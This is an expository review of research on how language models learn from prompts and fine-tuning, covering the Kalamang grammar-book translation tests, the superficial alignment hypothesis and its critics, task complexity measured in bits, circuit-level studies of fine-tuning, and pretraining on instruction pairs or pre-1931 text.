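Instruction tuning seems to make a model better at learning a rule that contradicts nothing it already knows, but worse at dropping an old one. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But when the labels were reversed, PaLM followed the reversal enough to score as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM never dropped below chance. Instruction tuning does not always prevent a model from adopting reversed labels, though, because text-davinci-002 belonged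 to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family and still did so.

Even a reversed label isn't entirely new, because a model that has learned to judge sentiment and has learned about opposites could select both and combine them. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. The selection account can be extended to explain any result, since "apply whatever rule the examples follow" could itself be a task learned in pretraining. So a useful test has to include specific information that pretraining couldn't have supplied.

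### A language from a book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, but it does have a 500-page grammar. In 2023, a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book tested how well models could translate with this grammar and other materials in their prompts. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for translating English into Kalamang, measured by overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. The first models scored 45.8, a linguist doing the same task scored 57.0, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1.

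Researchers disagree about whether models matched the linguist. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) describe them as falling short. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) note that the test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the human may have learned from the test itself. Either way, a model can't select Kalamang words it has never seen, so it must have learned some of them from the prompt.

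To find out which part of the book the models were learning from, Aycock and colleagues then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its explanations separately. The scores below use a version of the overlap scale that also takes word order into account.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
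| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations made up about four-fifths of the book's text, but Gemini scored only 0.7 points higher translating into Kalamang with the whole book than with the glossed sentences alone. The explanations alone doubled its score from 11.0 to 22.6, but a word list helped more. Gemini made little use of stated rules. It apparently learned words and phrases from the prompt and combined them with a general ability to translate that it already had.

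Later studies mostly agree. Shaw and colleagues repeated the test on Kanuri, a language with millions of speakers but little text online, using a 373-page grammar. Translated sentences helped most. The grammar alone was better than nothing but not good enough. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites a study in which grammatical information brought no improvement, and asking the model to reason step by step made its translations worse.

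A reference grammar is long and written for linguists, so these results don't prove that models can't apply written rules. Petty and colleagues tested whether they can by generating pairs of invented languages with new vocabularies. They gave models a formal grammar but no example translations. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, and another might match a word in one language to a word in the other. Each sentence had a known correct translation, so the team could require an exact match.

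GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language might need, and it also dropped when sentences were longer than 20 words. So GPT-5 could learn from rules alone, but it couldn't handle very many.

Habits from pretraining also affected some parts of the task more than others. The target language's word order made almost no difference, even when it was object-verb-subject, which fewer than 1% of human languages use, but the script mattered a lot. GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic, worse still with Hebrew, and got 0% right in Hebrew with vowel marks. Exact matching counts one misplaced mark as a failure, which may partly explain the 0% score. Still, the grammar was equally complete in every script, so the model had trouble producing unfamiliar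 characters even when the prompt contained them.

### Invented rules and old habits

Other recent benchmarks use deliberately new material. *CL-bench* (February 2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge given only in the prompt. According to Epoch AI, this includes fictional legal systems, new financial instruments and invented game rules. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The tasks also involve long procedures and difficult reasoning, so failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model couldn't learn the rules.

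*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on the same 80 problems in Python and in five obscure programming languages. Models solved all 80 in Python, but the best result in any of the other languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run in four directions across a grid. These languages are rare but not new, dating from the 1990s or so. They're also hard for people, who designed some of them as jokes or challenges, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap. Still, being able to solve a problem in Python wasn't enough to solve it in another language.

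An instruction can also contradict something the model has learned to do. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 such requests, including requests for code without comments, advice without bullet points and deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 75.7 out of 100. Models that reason before answering did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2, and the non-reasoning version scored 40.3. On requests for wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. *Inverse IFEval* attributes these habits mainly to fine-tuning, and such a large gap between two capable models fits that explanation. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about habits learned in pretraining.

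For current models, a better test is whether examples can make them answer against a fact they know. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts with several worked examples of a false rule, for instance in physics or statistics, followed by a question about the real world. They hinted that the rule was, for example, someone's personal theory, but never called it false. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.6% of the time and the false rule's answer 40.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 12.9% and 81.9%. Current models can clearly learn a rule from examples and apply it even when it contradicts what they know, and here they did so too readily. The hints were subtle, though, and some human readers would also assume that the question was about the rule they had just seen.

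Larger models were no better at resisting false rules. Among Qwen3 base models, the score on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 72.3% at 14 billion. But among answers that matched either the truth or the false rule, the share matching the truth fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%. Even the smallest model often followed false rules, whereas Krishna Kumar's small models never learned reversed labels. A model's prior for the answer to a particular physics question is probably much weaker than its prior for what "positive" means.

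The worked examples had more influence than the description of the false theory, much as with the grammar books. Removing the examples raised the true share by about 30 points on average, while removing the description raised it by 7.5. Further training can change how much weight a model gives to its prompt. Li and colleagues found that two existing methods for improving in-context learning made models more likely to follow false rules. They also found that fine-tuning models on a mixture of prompts, only some of which had a rule that applied to the question, made them better both at learning valid rules and at ignoring false ones.

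## How much does fine-tuning add to a pretrained model?

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could add new skills as well as bring out existing ones. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. A base model can write in many styles, from forum quarrels to encyclopedia entries, and on this view post-training mostly selects the style of a helpful assistant. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to fine-tune it.

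### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They then fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The 1,030 pairs that Hewitt and colleagues used are these 1,000 examples plus 30 dialogues.

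Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Claude's in 46%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In smaller runs, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but adding more examples alone did not.

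The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from members of the research team, who had talked to the colleagues writing the training prompts and shared some of their ideas about what to ask. The larger problem is that people judged which answer they liked better. That rewards a clear, friendly style, which is what fine-tuning can teach according to the hypothesis.

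### The critics

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a judge's preference between answers can be a misleading guide to their accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the same answers, preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate copy.

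They also fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, fact-combining questions and instruction following. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 4, accuracy would double with 16 times as many examples. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the model still seems to need more than a few examples to show everything it can do.

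GPT-4o also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis may hold for style and format but not for capabilities.

Their results show that fine-tuning does more than set a style, but not that the models learned new skills, because training might only have made an unreliable existing skill more dependable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats whether a skill is new or already present as the central question, and argues that the training method doesn't determine the answer. Good example answers can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does.

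Lambert accepts that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities, but he rejects the word "superficial". His article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025) compares a base model to a Formula 1 car at the start of the season. Teams keep the same chassis and engine all year, but the best ones gain more from improving the aerodynamics during the season than from a new chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, with most of its pretraining unchanged. But Lambert counts midtraining as part of post-training, and midtraining can add a lot, as it did to Olmo 3's maths scores.

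*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the strongest version of the hypothesis, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied. It bases this on a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after fine-tuning on only 1,000 samples, and proposes that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. Such a large gain from 1,000 samples is good evidence that much of the ability was already there, but we can infer little from it about what ten million samples could add.

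Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. A model's layers turn the text so far, $x$, into a vector $f(x)$, and a final output layer $W$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. They kept all the other layers of the base model fixed and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the output layer, so that the new scores

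$$(W + \Delta W)\, f(x)$$

imitated those of the official chat model. Since $f$ stays the same, they count whatever this recovers as superficial. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Model | Maths problems solved | Truthful, informative answers | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Base with retrained output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Official chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |

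Across the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, retraining the output layer recovered all of the safety gain, but on average only 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one problem about the price of pastries, the model with the retrained output layer set out the same steps as the chat model but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training also improves reasoning and the use of context, which a new output layer can't do.

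### Why the hypothesis was hard to test

People can read most of these results as evidence for or against the hypothesis, because *LIMA* didn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". When fine-tuning on 1,000 maths problems raises a model's score to 46.5%, a supporter can say the model already knew the maths and only learned to set out its steps, while a critic can say it learned to reason. *LIMA* also didn't specify how many examples count as few, or what score shows that a model has a capability.

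Supporters had a similar problem, because they relied on different kinds of evidence and there was no common unit for comparing them. Some cited how few examples fine-tuning needs, others how few parameters it has to change, and others, such as Lin and colleagues with their URIAL prompt, how much a prompt can do without any training.

### Measuring what is missing in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring in bits how much fine-tuning adds. On an ordinary computer, the shortest possible program that solves 70% of a set of school maths problems has to include everything needed to understand English and plan a solution, so it will probably be enormous. If the computer already has a pretrained language model, the program only has to contain whatever gets the model to solve the problems.

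A task $T$ here consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The *task complexity* at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, the length of the shortest one is $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information the model holds about the task is the difference,

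$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

If, to use invented numbers, the shortest program took a billion bits without the model and ten thousand with it, the model would hold almost all of the information needed. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small when $\theta$ is a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the length of a program against its score rather than setting a cut-off for "small".

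### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

Each way of adapting a model becomes a program made up of a Python script and a data file, and the program's length is their combined size. For a prompt, the data file contains the compressed text of the prompt. The script decompresses it and puts it before every test question.

The compression uses the language model. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a token with probability 0.001 takes about ten. Text that is already predictable to the model therefore adds very few bits.

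For fine-tuning, the file holds compressed training examples. The script unpacks one batch at a time and trains the model on it. After repeating the whole training run, the script uses the resulting model to answer the test questions.

The program can also store the result of training instead of the examples, usually as an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. A common type, LoRA, changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million parameters, the smallest possible LoRA adapter has 8,192, which take up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

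Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried all of these on SmolLM3 and on the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining. Prompts tended to give the best results among the shortest programs, stored examples among medium-sized ones, and adapters among the longest.

With an almost bare template, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits are the script: a prompt script takes 3,704 bits and a script that trains on examples takes 2,832, so the stored text can't have been much more than 1,500 bits. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph in a standard image dataset, reached 78.4%, and much larger programs did hardly any better.

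English-to-French translation was similar, with 3,992 bits raising Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. The models needed more for instruction following, reaching their best IFEval scores at slightly over ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

### Random weights and pretrained weights

Applying the same methods to a network with random weights shows how much of the final score depends on pretraining. On GSM8K, the best result for Olmo3-7B was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained ones. The methods included training on 395,000 maths problems, so the random network had plenty of examples by fine-tuning standards. With this kind and amount of data, pretraining seems to have been necessary for school maths. But the learning rates suited a pretrained model, so a random network might do somewhat better with settings chosen for it.

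On IFEval, the model fine-tuned from random weights scored 26.6%, and the model fine-tuned after pretraining scored 68.5%. The first model probably scored as high as it did because the automatic checks cover only rules such as using lowercase letters or no commas, not whether the response answers the accompanying request. Lowercase nonsense passes the lowercase rule, and an answer to the wrong question can easily contain no commas. The model could also learn common patterns from the 37,000 training examples written for this test.

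So 26.6% is better read as a floor, a score a model can get without understanding the instructions, and pretraining added about 42 points to it. If the floor is similar for Llama-3-8B under Xie and colleagues' scoring method, much of that model's 36.0% on IFEval after training on article continuations may not reflect any understanding of the rules.

Reaching the best possible score took far more information than reaching a good one. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only at about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model, since three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so the program apparently contained a complete fine-tuned copy, which would make the original model unnecessary. The compressed maths training set is only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training would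 be more than a thousand times shorter. The shortest program for that score is therefore probably far smaller than 6.2 gigabytes.

After post-training, the models needed much shorter programs to perform well. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but for the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the drop in program length to give a precise meaning to the idea that post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

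The team acknowledges that training on similar tasks could also partly explain the result. Both models' post-training data included problems from GSM8K's training set and instructions in the style of IFEval. The comparison also seems to include the effects of midtraining, which contained a lot of maths.

### Do the bits answer the critics?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and Lambert that reaching a good score is a different target from reaching the best possible one. A few hundred bytes can be enough for 72%, while a few more points may take hundreds of times as many. On this view, a power law in the number of examples is unsurprising. But this version of the claim is weaker than the original. *LIMA* suggested that a small set of examples would be sufficient, while the new version allows fine-tuning to add any amount of information when the target is near the best possible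 score. And without a cut-off for "small", it's hard to say what result would prove the new version wrong.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. In Llama-2-7B that layer has more than 100 million parameters, yet it can only use the vector the earlier layers produce. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, it gave long programs with low scores. So failing to recover the maths gains this way doesn't show that fine-tuning had to add much. The pastry example still matters because the chat model had improved at something beyond style, even if a short program could produce the same improvement.

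A program's length doesn't measure how new its contents are. The rules of an invented card game might fit into a few hundred bits, yet they would be new to every model. A thousand random ten-digit phone numbers take about 33,000 bits, over seven times as much as the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and storing them involves no skill. The measure therefore works best for estimating how much information was missing, and it doesn't distinguish between a fact, a skill and a hint.

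The practical limits of the method are also considerable:

- No procedure can compute task complexity in general, so each figure is only an upper bound, and someone may find a shorter program.
- The team had no good way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$ without a model, so it couldn't calculate the information $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ itself.
- Software libraries don't count towards a program's length. In principle, someone could hide an entire solution in one, although the team did not do this.
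- The work of finding a program doesn't count either. A tiny adapter may be the product of training on hundreds of thousands of examples, so a short program isn't necessarily cheap to make.

### Where the change sits in the network

A change that takes few bits to describe can alter a model's computation at every level, just as a short prompt can. Researchers compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to see what changed. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another, and other components that process each position separately. A *circuit* is a group of components that together carry out a task.

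Early studies mostly found that fine-tuning reuses what the pretrained model already has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" around them. Abilities that seemed lost returned after a few steps of further training on a related task.

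Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that fine-tuning strengthened and extended a circuit already present in Llama-7B. They gave the model sentences about objects in seven boxes and asked it what was in one of them. The base model was right 66% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic was right 82% of the time. In the base model, 72 attention heads were enough for its full performance. The same heads reached 73% in the fine-tuned model. Reaching 82% took a larger circuit of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72.

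Instruction tuning can change behaviour a great deal while leaving most of a circuit in place. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for instance by saying that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Three base models went along with the prompt 65% to 87% of the time, while their instruction-tuned versions did so only 22% to 37% of the time. Yet eight or nine of the ten most important attention heads were the same before and after tuning, though the connections between heads overlapped less. But when the prompt contained a longer, more convincing passage about Messi's basketball career, the tuned models went along with it at least 88% of the time.

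The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that improve performance most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the last layers changed most and the middle ones stayed fairly stable. But when they trained only one block of layers at a time, intermediate layers gave the best results and the last layers did poorly. On GSM8K, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with only intermediate layers trained, compared with 28% when a similar number of trainable parameters was spread over all the layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) also found the largest changes in the upper layers, but the closest link to better performance in the middle ones.

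The evidence on the earliest layers conflicts. Zhao and colleagues got poor results from training them alone, while in *DiaBlo* (2025) this gave the best results. Llama3-8B scored 60.7% on GSM8K with only its first eight layers trained, 58.9% with the next eight, 40.5% with the eight after that and 31.6% with the last eight. The studies used different training methods, which may explain the conflict. Both are evidence against the idea that a change near the output is enough for maths. However, both tested how well particular layers can learn when trained alone, and ordinary fine-tuning may not make its changes in the layers that learn best.

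Another approach compares a model's internal representations with its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. The classifiers separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered badly when asked, and post-training fixed their answers. This is one of the clearest cases of post-training bringing out something a model already had.

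Post-training can also make a model use its knowledge less well. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. The models' internal states again contained the information, but their answers mostly did not reflect it, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change happened during fine-tuning and came mainly from weights in the early layers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

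Whether fine-tuning has to change the early layers may depend on how the pretrained model already interprets a request. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested this by joining the early layers of a base model to the late layers of a fine-tuned one. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for maths, made its preferred next token around 30 times more likely relative to the base model's choice, whether they were joined to the base model's early layers or their own. The late layers of five instruction-tuned models depended much more on their own early layers. On average, they made the tuned model's preferred token about 11 times more likely with those layers, but only about twice as likely with the base model's.

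These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two copies of a base model learned to give the same answers in four formats, such as plain text or JSON. One copy was trained with ordinary requests for each format, and the other with invented codes such as "::DAX::". Both learned to use the right format almost every time, but with the codes, the late layers relied much more on changes in the early ones. This happened in all six pairs of training runs, across two base models. A natural explanation is that pretraining had already taught the early layers what "JSON" means, while fine-tuning had to teach them what "::DAX::" means.

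## Can instruction following be learned without ordinary pretraining?

Researchers have trained networks with random initial weights to follow commands in simulated worlds, where a program could check whether the network had done what it was told. At the start, every word was as meaningless to these networks as a code such as "::DAX::" is to a language model that hasn't been trained on its meaning.

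### Commands in simulated worlds

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues trained an agent, a network that receives an image at each moment and chooses how to move. In the basic task, the agent stood in a room with two objects and received a one-word instruction, such as "striped" or "larger". It gained a point for picking the right object and lost a point for picking the wrong one. It had 59 words to learn.

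With these rewards alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes (attempts at the task). It started to learn when the team also trained it to predict things such as what it would see after its next movement and which instruction word fitted the scene in front of it. These tasks resemble the pretraining objective, but the agent made predictions about its own surroundings and learned from them alongside the rewards.

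Earlier learning also helped. An agent that already knew 20 words learned 20 new ones faster than an agent that knew two, which was faster than an untrained one. The untrained agent spent much of its early training learning to see and move. For a harder task, fetching an object from a particular room, the agent needed four lessons of increasing difficulty and could pass each only after passing the one before.

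After training, the agent could follow some instructions it had never received. It handled new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, and it applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, measured how much training this kind of learning takes. Their agent moved around a simple two-dimensional grid, following commands from a small, formally defined part of English, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The table shows how much training the agent needed to succeed 99% of the time, either by imitating demonstrations or by reinforcement learning.

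| Task | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to the red ball, among varied objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Pick up an object, sometimes described by its location | 204,000–241,000 | 1.4–1.6 million |
| Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
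| Go to a named object in a maze | 341,000–409,000 | 0.8–2.0 million |

On the hardest level, which combined all the skills, the agent succeeded only 77% of the time after a million demonstrations. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that agents would have to learn at least a thousand times more efficiently before a person could realistically teach one. Some of this inefficiency came from the network's design rather than from starting with random weights. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the network, which raised the score on the hardest level to 90.4% and made reinforcement learning up to three times as efficient.

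Training on an easier level first could save a lot of data, but only if it was the right level. An agent that had learned to go to named objects in one room needed only 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn the pick-up task. The same preparation roughly halved the number needed for the maze task. Practice in a maze with just one object, where the agent could ignore the instruction, raised the number needed for the maze task to between 444,000 and 602,000. Practice at connecting words with objects seems to have been more useful than practice at getting around.

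According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019), agents that took instructions directly as input had to learn each primitive skill from single-sentence instructions before they could follow a sequence of instructions.

### Adding a pretrained text encoder

All these agents learned from commands generated by a program, which differ from the way people talk. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining on text would help an agent understand people's own wording. They trained agents in a simulated room on commands such as "Put a mug on the tray", which together used only 19 different words. Then they collected instructions from people, who used 180 different words and made many typing errors.

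Some agents learned to process language from scratch. Others used BERT, a model Google had pretrained on text. The team froze BERT's weights so that training in the room couldn't change them. The team also trained some agents on commands with random typing errors.

| How the agent processed language | Trained commands | First object renamed ("cup" for "mug") | Both objects renamed | People's own wording |
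|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 98% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| Learned from scratch, with typing errors | 97% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 94% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer and typing errors | 98% | 88% | 70% | 70% |

Pretraining made almost no difference on the trained commands, but it helped when the words changed, because an agent could not learn from the room that a cup is much the same as a mug. On free-form instructions, the best agent did about as well as people, who succeeded about 69% of the time.

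The rise from 42% to 70% on people's own wording overstates BERT's contribution. Training with typing errors raised the agent without BERT to 56%, which is higher than the agent with BERT scored when trained without them. Comparing 56% with 70% is fairer, though the agent that scored 70% also had an extra layer.

These experiments show that a network can learn to follow commands without pretraining on text, if the vocabulary is small and a program can supply hundreds of thousands of demonstrations or rewards. Pretraining supplied the rest of the language, including the words that the task designers hadn't anticipated.

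### Pretraining only on instructions and answers

A network could also learn from text alone without ordinary documents, if it had enough pairs of instructions and answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned a network with random initial weights on maths problems. It learned almost no maths, but it had far less data than a model normally gets in pretraining.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, created enough pairs to fill a whole pretraining run. They did this in four steps:

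1. They collected questions and requests that people had typed into search engines, forums and chatbots. A small language model replaced the specific details with blanks, producing about 18 million templates. One of them was "what effects does (a medical or psychological condition) have?"
2. A second model matched each web document with templates that it could both fill in and answer. The template about medical conditions, for instance, matched a forum argument about diabetes and flossing.
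3. A third model filled in the blanks and wrote the answer, mostly by marking passages to copy. Here the instruction became "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer was a short opening followed by a forum user's account of gum disease and dry mouth, spelling mistakes included. At least 80% of the text in an answer had to come from the document.
4. A fourth model graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those that scored at least 4.

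Each document produced about three pairs on average. The team then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on only these pairs. One run made four passes over 23 billion tokens, and the other made one pass over 300 billion tokens. The larger dataset was more than six times the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Think.

For comparison, the team trained other models on the same number of tokens from either the original documents or versions that earlier projects had rewritten. WRAP rephrases documents, Instruction Pre-Training adds questions and answers to them, and Nemotron-CC mixes several kinds of rewriting. GPT-5 mini scored the answers on MT-Bench-101 and on MixEval, a collection of questions from academic benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the FineInstructions model's answers on AlpacaEval.

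| Training data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | FineInstructions wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 17.8% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 2.8 | |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| WRAP | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Nemotron-CC, questions and answers only | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
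| Nemotron-CC, full mixture | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | |

So a model can learn to answer instructions without being trained to continue ordinary documents. It is less clear whether this is a better way to make an assistant, because the model trained on original documents was tested without the fine-tuning a developer would do in practice. Response tuning greatly improved base models with only about a thousand answers, so a little fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap.

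The individual MixEval scores suggest that the pairs improved the model's use of information it is given more than its recall of facts. With 300 billion tokens, accuracy on DROP, which tests reasoning about a given passage, rose from 13.6% with the original documents to 38.0% with the pairs. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests recall, rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%. In the smaller run, TriviaQA accuracy rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, so the pairs may help a model learn facts sooner when it has less text to learn from.

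The advantage also depended on the size of the model and the type of test. At 7 billion parameters, FineInstructions still led ordinary pretraining on MixEval, 42.6% to 33.0%, but scored 4.3 against 4.4 on the open-ended requests of MT-Bench-101. Patel and colleagues expect ordinary pretraining to be better at predicting ordinary text, but they didn't measure this.

The content of pretraining changed much less than its format. Most of each answer still came from a web document, and the pairs covered a huge range of subjects. The pipeline also relied on language models that had been through ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, produced the examples used to train the smaller models to write templates and answers. These models had already worked out which question each passage answers, which an ordinary base model has to learn from raw text. FineInstructions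 therefore shows that the pairs can replace continuous documents, provided that other models have already been trained on such documents.

### Pretraining on text from before 1931

FineInstructions kept the web's content but changed its format. Models trained only on historical text still learn from ordinary documents, but their training data excludes the modern web, including any chatbot transcripts. They can therefore help settle whether base models' ability to match requests with answers comes from chatbot transcripts or from older kinds of text.

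Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model in *Introducing talkie*. They pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then turned this base model into a conversation partner in three stages.

First, they fine-tuned it on instruction-answer pairs made from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. A cookbook is easy to convert because the name of a dish can become a request and the recipe can become the answer.

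The team then used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to make better answers more likely relative to worse ones. They wrote prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, talkie produced answers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. On prompts held back from training, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

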